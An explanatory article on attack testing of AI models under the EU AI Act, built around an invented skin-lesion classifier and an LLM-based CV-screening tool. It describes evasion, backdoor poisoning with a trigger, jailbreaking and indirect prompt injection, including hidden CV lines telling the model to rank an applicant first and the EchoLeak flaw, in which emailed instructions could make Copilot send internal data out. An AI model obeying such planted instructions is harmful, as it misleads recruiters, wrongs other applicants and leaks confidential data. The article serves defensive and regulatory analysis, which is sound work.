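# Attack testing of trained models in high-risk AI systems, before and after they are sold

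## Attacks on trained models and the systems they threaten

Attack testing means testing a machine-learning model, or a product built around one, by attacking it as an adversary would. A tester might alter a photograph until an image classifier mislabels it, hide instructions in a document that a language model will process, or send a model thousands of queries to work out whose records were in its training data. Legal texts usually call this adversarial testing, and security staff often call it red-teaming. The research field behind it, adversarial machine learning, has roots in 2004 work on spam filters. It grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to construct inputs that neural networks misclassify. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, counted more than 11,000 papers published on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

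The European Union's AI Act has made these attacks a matter of product law. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as diagnostic devices and hiring tools, including a cybersecurity requirement in Article 15. Lawmakers, standards bodies and companies now have to decide how much attack testing that requirement implies, and whether a company should have to run such a test, or pass it, before selling the product.

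An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is the whole product, which includes the model and the data processing, interfaces, filters and connected software around it. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft cybersecurity standard from two of Europe's standards bodies, makes the same distinction. It matters because some attacks work only where the model connects to the rest of the product.

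### What training leaves behind

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, software repeatedly feeds the model examples with known answers, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. After training, the parameters stay the same until the developer issues an update, so every input until then goes through the same arithmetic.

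An attacker can turn this procedure around. Training holds the examples fixed and varies the parameters to reduce the loss; the attacker holds the parameters fixed and varies the input to increase it. Write $f_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$, $x$ for an input, $y$ for the correct answer and $L$ for the loss. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$, no larger than some limit $\varepsilon$, that solves

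$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y).$$

The limit keeps the change small enough that a person looking at the altered input would still give the right answer. The gradient calculations that developers use for training also work here, because they show which direction of change in each pixel raises the error.

These attacks do not require a bug in the code, and a line-by-line review would find no errors, because the software does exactly the arithmetic its programmers intended. The weakness is in the model's parameters. Training constrains the model's behaviour on inputs that resemble the training examples, but far more inputs are possible. Researchers do not yet fully understand why such small changes to ordinary inputs can make a model fail. One possible explanation in NIST's survey is that image models rely on "non-robust features", patterns in the pixels that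 do not match what people perceive.

Trained models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a July 2022 workshop of security practitioners, researchers, lawyers and officials. A vendor can patch a conventional flaw, but the equivalent for a model may be retraining, which can be expensive, may not be feasible, and can worsen performance on ordinary inputs. Companies may therefore be more likely to leave systems with known weaknesses online and try to limit the damage. Workshop participants also found it hard to define an attack. Sunglasses, for example, make it harder for a face-recognition camera to identify someone, but it would be odd to call everyone who wears them an attacker.

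Cryptographers can prove some schemes secure under stated conditions, but according to NIST, no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. People rely on many defences because they appear to work. Testers therefore need to attack models to look for weaknesses, though if they fail to break a model, they have shown only that those particular attempts failed.

### Two example systems

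Two invented products make the attacks easier to picture.

One example is a skin-lesion classifier inside a medical device. A nurse photographs a mole with a hand-held camera. The device's software resizes the picture and passes it to an image model, which estimates the probability that the mole is malignant. The device recommends referral to a specialist if the probability is above a set threshold. The manufacturer trained the model on labelled photographs, starting from a general image network that anyone can download.

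The other is a CV-screening tool built on a language model. The company that sells it to employers has never trained a language model and pays a large developer for access to one through a programming interface. The tool extracts the text from each applicant's PDF, combines it with the job description and scoring instructions, sends everything to the model, and turns the reply into a ranked list for the recruiter.

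The CV tool and the lesion classifier are likely to face different attackers. Every applicant fully controls one input to the CV tool and wants a particular result from it, whereas a patient with a mole normally wants an accurate result. Someone attacking the lesion classifier would need an unusual motive, such as billing fraud or sabotage, and a way to alter the image or the skin before the model processes it. Participants in the workshop that Musser and colleagues describe suspected that attacks would be most common where defeating a model brings clear financial gain or, for a state, strategic advantage. By that reasoning, the CV tool is the more likely target, although a successful attack on the lesion classifier could do far more harm to the person affected.

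### Attacks that change the output

Evasion is the classic attack on a classifier. The attacker crafts an input, called an adversarial example, that makes the trained model give a wrong output. For the lesion classifier, an attacker could slightly change the pixel values in a photograph of a melanoma so that the model scores the melanoma as harmless, though a dermatologist would still recognise it.

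An attacker can also make the change to a physical object. Researchers have printed glasses frames that mislead face-recognition systems, and have put black and white stickers on road signs so that a classifier misread them. They have also built "universal" perturbations, single patterns that cause errors when added to almost any image. NIST notes that such patterns also work across networks with different architectures, which suggests that models trained for the same task have similar boundaries between their classes.

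How much the attacker knows affects the method more than the outcome, so keeping a model's parameters secret makes an attack harder but does not prevent it. An attacker with white-box access sees the parameters and can compute gradients directly. An attacker with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, and has to estimate which changes to an input will help by submitting many slightly different versions. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to do this. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and submit the resulting inputs to the real target. The maker of the lesion device has some reason to worry about this method, since an attacker can start from the same public network.

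Language models have an additional weakness because they receive their developer's instructions and the material they have to process as one sequence of text, and they cannot reliably distinguish instructions to follow from text to process. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in the model's input to change what the model does. CEN-CENELEC distinguish direct injection, in which the attacker gives the instructions to the system during the interaction, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants them in data that the system processes later, such as a document or a web page.

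In an indirect attack on the CV tool, an applicant adds a line in white one-point type telling the model to rank this candidate first. The recruiter sees a blank margin, but the PDF reader extracts the line with the rest of the text, and it reaches the model next to the scoring instructions. The attack depends on a PDF reader that passes on invisible text, a prompt that mixes instructions with documents, and a model that follows the planted line. Testing the language model on its own would not cover the PDF reader.

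Besides changing a score, planted instructions can make a system give away data or stop working properly, so NIST's classification also lists indirect prompt injection under attacks on privacy and availability. Ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to availability attacks too. In an energy-latency attack, an attacker with only black-box access submits inputs that increase the model's computing time.

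### Attacks that extract information

Some attackers want to extract information rather than change a particular result. A model's parameters carry traces of its training data, and the model often responds a little differently to examples from that data, typically with more confidence. NIST classes attacks that exploit these traces as privacy attacks. CEN-CENELEC call them confidentiality attacks, which is the better label here because some of the secrets are commercial. The entries for the CV tool in the first four rows below assume that its maker had a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on an employer's past applications.

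| Attack | What the attacker learns | Skin-lesion classifier | CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a given record belonged to the training data | That a known person's photograph came from a set of cancer patients | That a known person once applied to this employer |
| Attribute inference | A sensitive detail of a training record | A patient's diagnosis | An applicant's state of health |
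| Model inversion, or data reconstruction | The content or features of training records | An approximate image of a patient's skin | Passages from old CVs |
| Property inference | Facts about the training data as a whole | The share of patients with dark skin | The share of women among past applicants |
| Model extraction | Parameters, architecture or a working imitation | A rival's copy of the classifier | An imitation of the scoring |
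| Prompt extraction | Hidden instructions | Does not apply | The scoring criteria |

An attacker can also use stolen information to prepare an evasion attack. An imitation of the lesion classifier can serve as the substitute model that a black-box attacker needs, and an applicant who has obtained the scoring criteria knows what to write in the invisible line. Researchers have trained an imitation of a real product, the email-protection system of the security company Proofpoint, and used what they learned from it to get past the original.

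### Tampering before training ends

Unlike all of these attacks, poisoning happens before training ends. The attacker alters training data or a pre-trained component, and the damage remains when the finished model is in use. Crude poisoning that degrades the model across the board shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. Poisoning is harder to detect when it leaves general performance intact and changes the output only for a few chosen inputs, or only when a trigger is present.

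Someone could contribute photographs of melanomas to a public collection, each labelled "benign" and marked with a small blue dot in one corner. If the manufacturer of the lesion device trains a model on that collection, the model can classify normal photographs as well as any other model, but it scores a melanoma as harmless when the photograph has a blue dot in the corner. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. The model passes the manufacturer's accuracy test because none of the test photographs contain the blue dot.

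A backdoor attacker must influence both the training data and the later input, and NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require both. An adversary with limited money can control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use, and in "clean-label" variants the attacker does not need to falsify the labels. Both example companies also build on models whose training they did not supervise. The device maker started from a downloaded network, and the seller of the CV tool rents a model whose training data it has probably never seen. A finished model can therefore contain a backdoor that its provider had no part in creating, and a tester who looks for it has to guess the trigger.

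CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard defines data poisoning more broadly than NIST does. NIST confines it to the training stage, while the draft also includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while it is in use. If the CV tool looked up old hiring records before scoring a new applicant, a falsified record would count as data poisoning under the draft. A provider who commissions a "poisoning test" should check which meaning the tester has in mind.

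### Attacks by models

In attack testing as described here, the model is the target. News coverage in 2026 often used "AI attack" to mean an attack that a model carries out. These attacks usually involve agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The victim is somebody's computer network, and the model is the attacker or the attacker's instrument. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) treats the malicious misuse of agents as a separate governance problem from unreliable performance.

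Both can happen in one incident. If an agent can send emails or run commands, a planted instruction may lead it to damage whatever it has access to. NIST lists the compromise of connected resources among the attacks on generative systems. Neither example product can act on other systems in this way. A successful injection against the CV tool produces a wrong ranking, which a recruiter then acts on.

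### When the law treats a system as high-risk

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) describes two routes to high-risk status under the AI Act. The first covers systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical-device law. The second covers systems that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights in an area listed in Annex III, such as education, employment or law enforcement. The skin-lesion device falls under the first route and the CV tool under the second. The European Commission's official overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use.

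The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. They apply when the provider places the system on the market, meaning makes it available in the EU for the first time. Before then, the provider needs a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Depending on the kind of system, either the provider or an outside organisation called a notified body carries out this check. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, supply the detail. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

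The standards are late. Nolte and colleagues give 30 April 2025 as the Commission's original deadline, but the draft on cybersecurity went out for comment only in May 2026, and it is marked on its cover as not yet to be referred to as a European Standard. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. In it, lawmakers cited the delay to the standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I. The CV tool therefore comes under the duties eight months before the lesion device.

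The term "stand-alone" can be confusing in press reports. The National Law Review, for instance, uses "stand-alone high-risk systems under Annex III" to mean complete systems that are not part of a regulated product. The phrase does not refer to a model that a developer supplies without an application.

The high-risk duties apply to a CV tool placed on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. Some tools in daily use could therefore stay outside the new requirements for years, which is one reason to look at how often anyone attacks such systems in practice.

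### What people have seen outside the laboratory

Few real attacks have been documented compared with the amount of research on them. Musser and colleagues wrote in 2023 that attacks had mostly occurred in research settings, with some evidence of hackers exploiting deep-learning systems in the real world. Several well-known attacks on commercial products were also demonstrations. Researchers evaded the security company Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email filter, and no one reported criminals doing the same. Such demonstrations show that a product was vulnerable, but not how many attackers have tried to exploit it.

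Criminals have tried to get past face recognition. NIST reports that ID.me, which verifies identities for US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up pictures and videos of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits. The figure leaves out successful attempts that nobody noticed, and it can't be turned into a rate without the total number of checks. In a later case, federal prosecutors said that a man in New Jersey had used wigs to get fake driver's licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

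A commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords) sent inputs it could not classify confidently to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose work NIST summarises, examined 4,600 of these cases and identified 100 adversarial examples, about 2%. That share excludes the most successful attacks, which would be pages the detector confidently classified as legitimate and so did not send to the analysts.

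The attackers in that study cropped, masked or blurred images, without solving any optimisation problem. Masks and wigs are cruder still. These attacks fit poorly with the draft European standard's definition of an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", although the draft's separate definition of model evasion is broad enough to include a wig. A provider who tested only against tiny, mathematically optimal pixel changes would have prepared for the attack that dominates the research literature but might have missed the ones in these two cases.

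Hiring has the most extensive counts of such attacks. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports an analysis by Duke University and partners in academia and industry, who found concealed instructions in at least 1% of about 200,000 CVs. However, a law firm's discussion of the risk to employers (Mintz, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the hidden content was padding (invented skills, fictitious jobs, copied job descriptions) and the rest was commands to the model. The two accounts are consistent if "prompt injection" covers both kinds of hidden text, which is how the researchers use the term. In that case, roughly 2,000 CVs contained hidden text, and probably only a couple of hundred or fewer contained a command to the model.

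Under CEN-CENELEC's definition, indirect prompt injection requires embedded instructions, and a hidden list of fake qualifications contains none. Such a list is closer to evasion, and closer still to lying. Testing the CV tool only with embedded instructions would therefore miss the trick that applicants use most.

The 1% is also an average over several years, so the current rate of planted commands may be higher, though these figures don't show by how much. More than half of the CVs came from employers' applicant-tracking systems over six and a half years, much of it before language models were common in hiring. Recruiters and companies told reporters that the chatbot version of the trick took off in 2025, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025).

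ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the United States, detects hidden text in around 100,000 CVs a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Max Leaming, who heads the company's work on AI and data science and is the source of these figures, told The Independent that the 10% applies only to CVs that went through the company's new scanning system, and that the share among all CVs is probably in single digits. The 10% is much higher than the Duke team's 1%, but the two figures do not contradict each other, because ManpowerGroup was counting hidden text of any kind in its own applicant pool. Both figures depend on what the detection software could find, and neither shows how many of these applicants rose in a ranking because of the hidden text.

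The same trick has turned up in academic publishing. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions for AI tools to give favourable reviews in 17 research papers on a public preprint server. The count includes only papers the reporters found by searching, so it is a minimum, and it can't be used to estimate the share of papers affected or how many reviewers had handed their work to a language model.

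EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed that indirect injection can also extract confidential data from a widely sold product. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker could email an employee instructions written for the assistant. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering the employee's question, the instructions could make it send internal company data to the attacker's server, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that it had affected no customers. EchoLeak therefore does not count as a real attack, but it shows that a large, well-resourced provider sold a system with this weakness, which outside researchers found.

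## Cybersecurity duties for a model on its own and for a model inside a system

Microsoft could fix EchoLeak because it ran the whole product on its own servers. Responsibility is harder to assign when one company sells a hiring tool and another developed the language model inside it, or when a device maker builds on an image network published by a third party. The AI Act makes the provider of the finished system responsible for that system's cybersecurity. Developers who supply only a model have narrower duties, and some have almost none.

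In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the articles that divide up this responsibility. It also postponed the high-risk duties, but it left Article 15, which contains the cybersecurity requirement, unchanged.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15(1) requires a high-risk system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently on all three throughout its lifecycle. Article 16 makes the provider responsible for this, whoever supplied the parts. Neither article explicitly requires attack testing. The Act's testing duties are in Article 9, on risk management, and the draft standard prEN 18282 would add the detail.

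Paragraph 4 of Article 15 covers unintended problems. It requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, either inside the system or in its surroundings. If the device maker switches to a camera whose pictures are slightly yellower and the classifier starts to miss melanomas, the device has a robustness problem even though nobody has attacked it. The paragraph also requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs shape its later inputs.

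Paragraph 5 requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's technical measures must address data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". Model poisoning here means tampering with pre-trained components, such as the image network that the device maker downloaded. The list does not name prompt injection, but Nolte and colleagues read it as non-exhaustive, and the Act describes evasion as the use of inputs designed to make a model err. That description fits a hidden line in a CV that makes the model rank the wrong person first.

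The term "model flaws" is harder to interpret. Programmers use "flaw" to mean a coding error, but the other attacks on the list work against models that run as designed. Nolte and colleagues found no established equivalent in machine-learning research and propose reading the term as any flaw that lets an attacker exploit a weakness specific to AI.

The Act refers to AI-specific vulnerabilities without defining them. Nolte and colleagues suggest imagining that the AI model is replaced with fixed rules written by people. If the vulnerability disappears, it was AI-specific. For the CV tool, this test separates the two kinds of hidden text that applicants use. A rule-based program that counted keywords would ignore a hidden command to rank the applicant first, so the weakness behind that trick is AI-specific. The same program would still give credit for a hidden list of invented skills. Such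 padding, which makes up most of the hidden text in real CVs, therefore exploits an ordinary system vulnerability, which the provider also has to address under the general wording of paragraph 5. However, the result depends on the imagined replacement. A program that read only the fields of a web form would ignore both tricks, which would make both weaknesses AI-specific.

The Act sets no figure for an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. According to Nolte and colleagues, the level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and the provider may leave an acceptable level of risk in place. They argue that the Act cannot demand complete resistance to attacks, because nobody can foresee every attack and attackers change their methods to get around defences.

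Nolte and colleagues also point to a difference in wording. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks, which suggests a stricter standard for faults. They reason that a provider has more control over its own system's errors than over what strangers do. This reading relies heavily on the three words "as … as possible". It would require the device maker to work harder against dirty lenses than against attacks, although a missed melanoma harms the patient equally in both cases. However, they describe the standard for attacks as only slightly lower.

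Paragraph 4 requires organisational as well as technical measures, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical ones. Having a recruiter read the full CV of every highly ranked candidate before inviting anyone is an organisational measure, and one of the cheapest defences for the CV tool. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether a provider has to arrange for such measures. The gap matters less because deployers, the organisations that use a system, must take both kinds of measures to follow the provider's instructions.

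### Accidents and attacks

The AI Act distinguishes accidents from attacks in a way that older EU law does not. It treats intended causes under cybersecurity and unintended ones under robustness. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which created a European scheme of cybersecurity certificates, defines a cyber threat as any circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt network and information systems, whether or not anyone intended it.

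Nolte and colleagues call this split artificial and trace it to the drafting history. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI placed resilience to attack under "technical robustness", and a 2020 Commission policy paper grouped it with robustness and accuracy. In 2021, the Commission's first draft of the Act moved resilience to attack to cybersecurity. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that guide courts without strictly binding them, still follows the older arrangement.

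Article 42(2) lets a provider rely on a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act to show that it meets the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15, as far as the certificate covers that requirement. But the certificate rests on a broader idea of cybersecurity than Article 15 does, so it is not obvious what the certificate has to cover.

Providers often cannot tell accidents from attacks. A nurse with an unsteady hand and someone who wants the device to fail can produce identical blurred photographs of a melanoma. The device maker would be wise to treat a failure on blurred images as a problem under both paragraphs, rather than spend much time deciding which one applies.

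Researchers add to the confusion by using "adversarial robustness" for resistance to deliberate manipulation and "non-adversarial robustness" for resistance to noise and changed conditions. Nolte and colleagues match the first term to cybersecurity in the Act and the second to robustness. If a laboratory gives the device maker a "robustness evaluation" that tests only adversarial examples, the maker gets evidence for the cybersecurity requirement but no evidence from it of how the model handles yellow pictures or unsteady hands.

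### Systems and models

Article 15 applies to systems, but researchers mostly measure the models inside them. A provider looking in the literature for a way to comply will find many techniques for making a classifier harder to fool, but much less on securing the product around it.

Nolte and colleagues respond by breaking the system into parts. Paragraph 5 refers separately to training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model, and they conclude that the provider must assess each component individually. The provider then combines the results to derive the performance of the whole system.

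*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a 2023 report from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, discusses the law as the Commission had proposed it. It treats the cybersecurity requirement as applying to the whole system and not directly to its internal components. The provider assesses the security risks of the complete design and may make up for a weak model with protection elsewhere. This option is important because no known technique makes a complex model fully resistant to attack. For some systems that use emerging AI techniques, however, protection around the model may not be enough, according to the report, and the provider may be unable to comply until better controls exist.

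Both readings require someone to examine the model, but they differ on what a bad result means. Suppose the lesion classifier fails badly against tiny pixel changes. If the device takes the photograph itself and nobody can alter the file before the model processes it, an attacker cannot make those changes, and the Joint Research Centre's approach would let the device comply as far as that attack is concerned. That seems reasonable, but protecting the file would not stop someone from altering the skin, so the provider would need to address that attack separately.

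Combining component results can also make a system look safer than it is. In the CV tool, the PDF reader is supposed to extract all the text, and the language model is supposed to follow instructions. Both might do well in their own tests, but the hidden line would still work because the weakness is in how the tool connects them. Nolte and colleagues call such interdependencies a challenge but do not explain how to account for them. The Joint Research Centre's approach is more convincing for deciding whether a product complies, though a provider will usually need component tests to find out where an attack got through.

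The choice of accuracy metric can distort results for both models and systems. Researchers often measure robustness as the difference between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy on manipulated ones, and the Act leaves the choice of accuracy metric to the provider. For example, a lesion classifier might label 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, including 45 of the 50 that show melanomas. If an attacker then makes it miss every melanoma and leaves the other photographs alone, overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 85.5%, while the share of melanomas detected falls from 90% to zero. Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks the most flattering metric, and they want standards to specify how to choose one.

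### Duties for a model on its own

A developer who supplies only a model has not placed a high-risk system on the market, so Article 15 does not apply to them. Their duties depend instead on the kind of model.

The Act contains no cybersecurity requirement for an ordinary model built for one task. A laboratory could sell a lesion classifier's parameters to five device makers without breaching Article 15, even if it had never tested the classifier against attacks. Each device maker would then be responsible for the same untested model in its own device.

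General-purpose models, such as large language models, can perform tasks beyond those they were trained for. Article 53 requires their developers to document them and to give companies that build on them enough information to understand their capabilities and limitations. The seller of the CV tool should learn what tasks the model is meant for, what inputs it accepts and how to integrate it. The developer does not have to say how often the model obeys an instruction planted in a document, and may never have measured it. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence with public parameters are exempt from the duty to inform, unless the model carries systemic risk.

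A general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its capabilities could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes this if training the model took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as carrying systemic risk.

Article 55 requires developers of such models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, to identify and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also give the models and their physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The related recital lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, model theft and circumvention of safety measures among the dangers.

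In English, "adequate" protection under Article 55 might seem a lower standard than "appropriate" protection under Article 15. Nolte and colleagues consider this possible, since a developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model and so cannot tailor its protection to each one. But they point out that the German, French, Spanish and Italian versions each use a single word for both terms. All language versions of an EU law carry equal authority, so an argument from the English wording alone is rather weak.

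A clearer difference is that Article 55 has no counterpart to the robustness requirement, so it does not oblige the developer of a general-purpose model to make the model cope with noisy or unfamiliar data. If the language model scores CVs erratically when they contain spelling mistakes, the Act requires only the seller of the CV tool to deal with this.

The articles on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendments did not postpone them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, details how to comply. The European Parliament and Council changed how the Commission approves such codes. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate instead of adopting a formal implementing act. Parliament and Council also stated in a recital that codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity, so a developer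 can rely on an adequate code to show compliance but does not get the legal advantage of following a harmonised standard.

### Why the developer's tests do not cover the hiring tool

The supplier's adversarial testing under Article 55 has a different purpose from testing the CV tool for prompt injection. The Code of Practice names four risks that every developer who signs its safety chapter must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation of people. Testers try to get dangerous help from the model by getting past its safeguards, for instance by jailbreaking it, which means writing prompts that make it ignore its safety rules.

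An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV wants a better ranking. The request is harmless in itself, so a model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still follow it. The CV tool needs a model that treats the line as part of the applicant's document and does not act on it, which is a different ability from refusing dangerous requests. The developer's testers also did not have the tool's PDF reader, its scoring instructions or its recruiters. If the seller had the model fine-tuned on past applications, the developer's testers did not test that version either.

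Weaknesses in hiring tools might themselves amount to a systemic risk. If most tools in Europe relied on the same language model, a single reliable trick could distort hiring across the labour market, and the definition of systemic risk protects fundamental rights, among other interests. The model's developer might then have good reason to test for such weaknesses. But the results would show how the model responds in the developer's test set-up, and would not show whether the seller's own PDF reader passes on invisible text.

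The developer's other duty under Article 55, protecting the model itself, mostly means keeping thieves and intruders away from the parameters. This helps the seller indirectly, because an attacker who stole the parameters could use them to prepare white-box attacks. But some attacks, such as an applicant adding white text to a PDF, don't require stolen parameters.

### What suppliers owe the provider

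A provider who is responsible for somebody else's model needs the cooperation of the model's developer. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies a part of it must specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amended text expressly lists AI models among the things supplied. The European Parliament and Council also added a provision under which breaches of this duty can lead to administrative fines.

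The article sets no minimum for how much access is "necessary". For the CV tool, a useful agreement would at least permit the seller to attack the model through the programming interface, since a supplier's terms of use may forbid attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The seller would also want notice before the developer updates the model, because test results from the old version may not hold for the new one. A small company buying access from one of the largest developers may find it hard to negotiate these terms, although the Act also obliges the supplier to reach an agreement.

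An exception covers anyone who makes "tools, services, processes, or components, other than general-purpose AI models" available to the public under a free and open-source licence. The exception does not mention ordinary AI models, although the main rule now does. They probably count as components, since lawmakers would otherwise have had no reason to exclude general-purpose models. If so, the publishers of the device maker's image network do not need an agreement with the device maker, provided that the network's licence is free and open-source and does not merely allow people to download it at no cost.

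Article 53 exempts developers of open general-purpose models without systemic risk from providing documentation to companies that build on those models. Article 25(4) contains no such exemption, so a developer who has put a language model online for anyone to download would apparently need a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, even though the developer may not know that these companies exist. Guidance from the Commission would help, and the Act requires it to issue guidelines on Article 25.

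A company can also become a provider without developing anything. An employer that starts using a general office assistant to rank job applicants has changed the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one, so under Article 25 it takes on the provider's duties, including those in Article 15. The company that made the assistant must then help, which under the amended Article 25(2) can include supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving the employer targeted technical access for testing and validation.

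However, the maker owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and an employer who overlooked it would be responsible for the system's resistance to attack but would have no right under the Act to the maker's help. Article 25(4) has no similar opt-out for a developer that supplies a model to the provider of a high-risk system.

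### The route through the Cyber Resilience Act

Some providers can meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act through the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets security requirements for hardware and software products sold in the EU. Under the new Article 42(3) of the AI Act, a high-risk system within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting those requirements if it fulfils the conditions in Article 12(1) of that act. The European Parliament and Council copied this rule from the Cyber Resilience Act to make it more visible, and they stated that the relationship between the two laws should stay the same.

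This route covers only cybersecurity, so the provider still has to meet the accuracy and robustness requirements separately. Under Article 12(1), the provider's declaration of conformity must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. A company that has secured its passwords and software updates but never considered adversarial examples or poisoned data would not meet this condition.

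Neither example system is likely to benefit much. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products that fall under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, so the maker of the lesion device cannot use this route. The CV tool could qualify if employers install it as a program. If they only use it through a web browser, it is probably a service outside the Act's scope, although the Act does cover remote processing that a product needs to work.

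### Who owes what in the two examples

The lesion device is high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. EU device law places software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher, and a notified body must assess devices in those classes. The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so that AI used only for convenience or user assistance no longer counts. The manufacturer could not avoid high-risk status by calling its classifier an assistant for nurses, because under the new Article 6(1b) a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health, as missing a melanoma would.

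The disputes behind those amendments included how the AI Act should apply to medical devices. MedTech Europe, an industry association, reports that the Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements fully into sectoral law, including device law, but that the Council wanted to keep both sets of rules and prevailed. Machinery moved to Section B of Annex I, so most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly, but medical devices stayed in Section A. Device makers must therefore comply directly with Article 15 as well as with device law. Team-NB, which represents notified bodies for medical devices, says that the conformity assessment remains a single integrated procedure for both laws.

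This may change before the duties begin in August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where providers may follow product law instead of particular AI Act requirements, provided that product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission can limit Article 15 this way.

A separate proposal from December 2025 to revise device law goes further and may take medical devices out of the AI Act's high-risk requirements altogether, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026). Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the Parliament's public health committee has backed removing duplicate requirements and wants the Commission to write tailored rules for AI devices. The committee's position is not law, so the manufacturer still has to plan for Article 15. Most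 of that work would probably remain useful, since device law has its own cybersecurity requirements.

The seller of the CV tool could try to avoid high-risk status through Article 6(3), which exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. A tool that scores and ranks people would probably not qualify, because an Annex III system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk.

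Only the Commission can supervise general-purpose models, so it would oversee the language model's developer, while a national market surveillance authority would oversee the seller of the CV tool. A national inspector who found that the tool obeyed hidden instructions could act against the seller, but the Commission would have to handle questions about how the developer had tested the model. If the developer sold a hiring tool of its own, the Commission's AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool.

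The table assumes that the image network has a free and open-source licence and is not a general-purpose model, and that the language model carries systemic risk.

| Who | What they owe on cybersecurity | Articles | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the lesion device | Appropriate resistance to attack for the whole device, including the downloaded network | 15, 16 | 2 August 2028 |
| Publishers of the image network | Nothing under the AI Act | Exception in 25(4) | – |
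| Clinic that uses the device | Technical and organisational measures to follow the maker's instructions | 26 | 2 August 2028 |
| Seller of the CV tool | Appropriate resistance to attack for the whole tool, including the rented model | 15, 16 | 2 December 2027 |
| Developer of the language model | Information for companies that build on the model | 53 | 2 August 2025 |
| | Adversarial testing for systemic risks, and protection of the model itself | 55 | 2 August 2025 |
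| | A written agreement with the seller on information, access and assistance | 25(4) | 2 December 2027 |
| Employer that uses the tool | Technical and organisational measures to follow the seller's instructions | 26 | 2 December 2027 |

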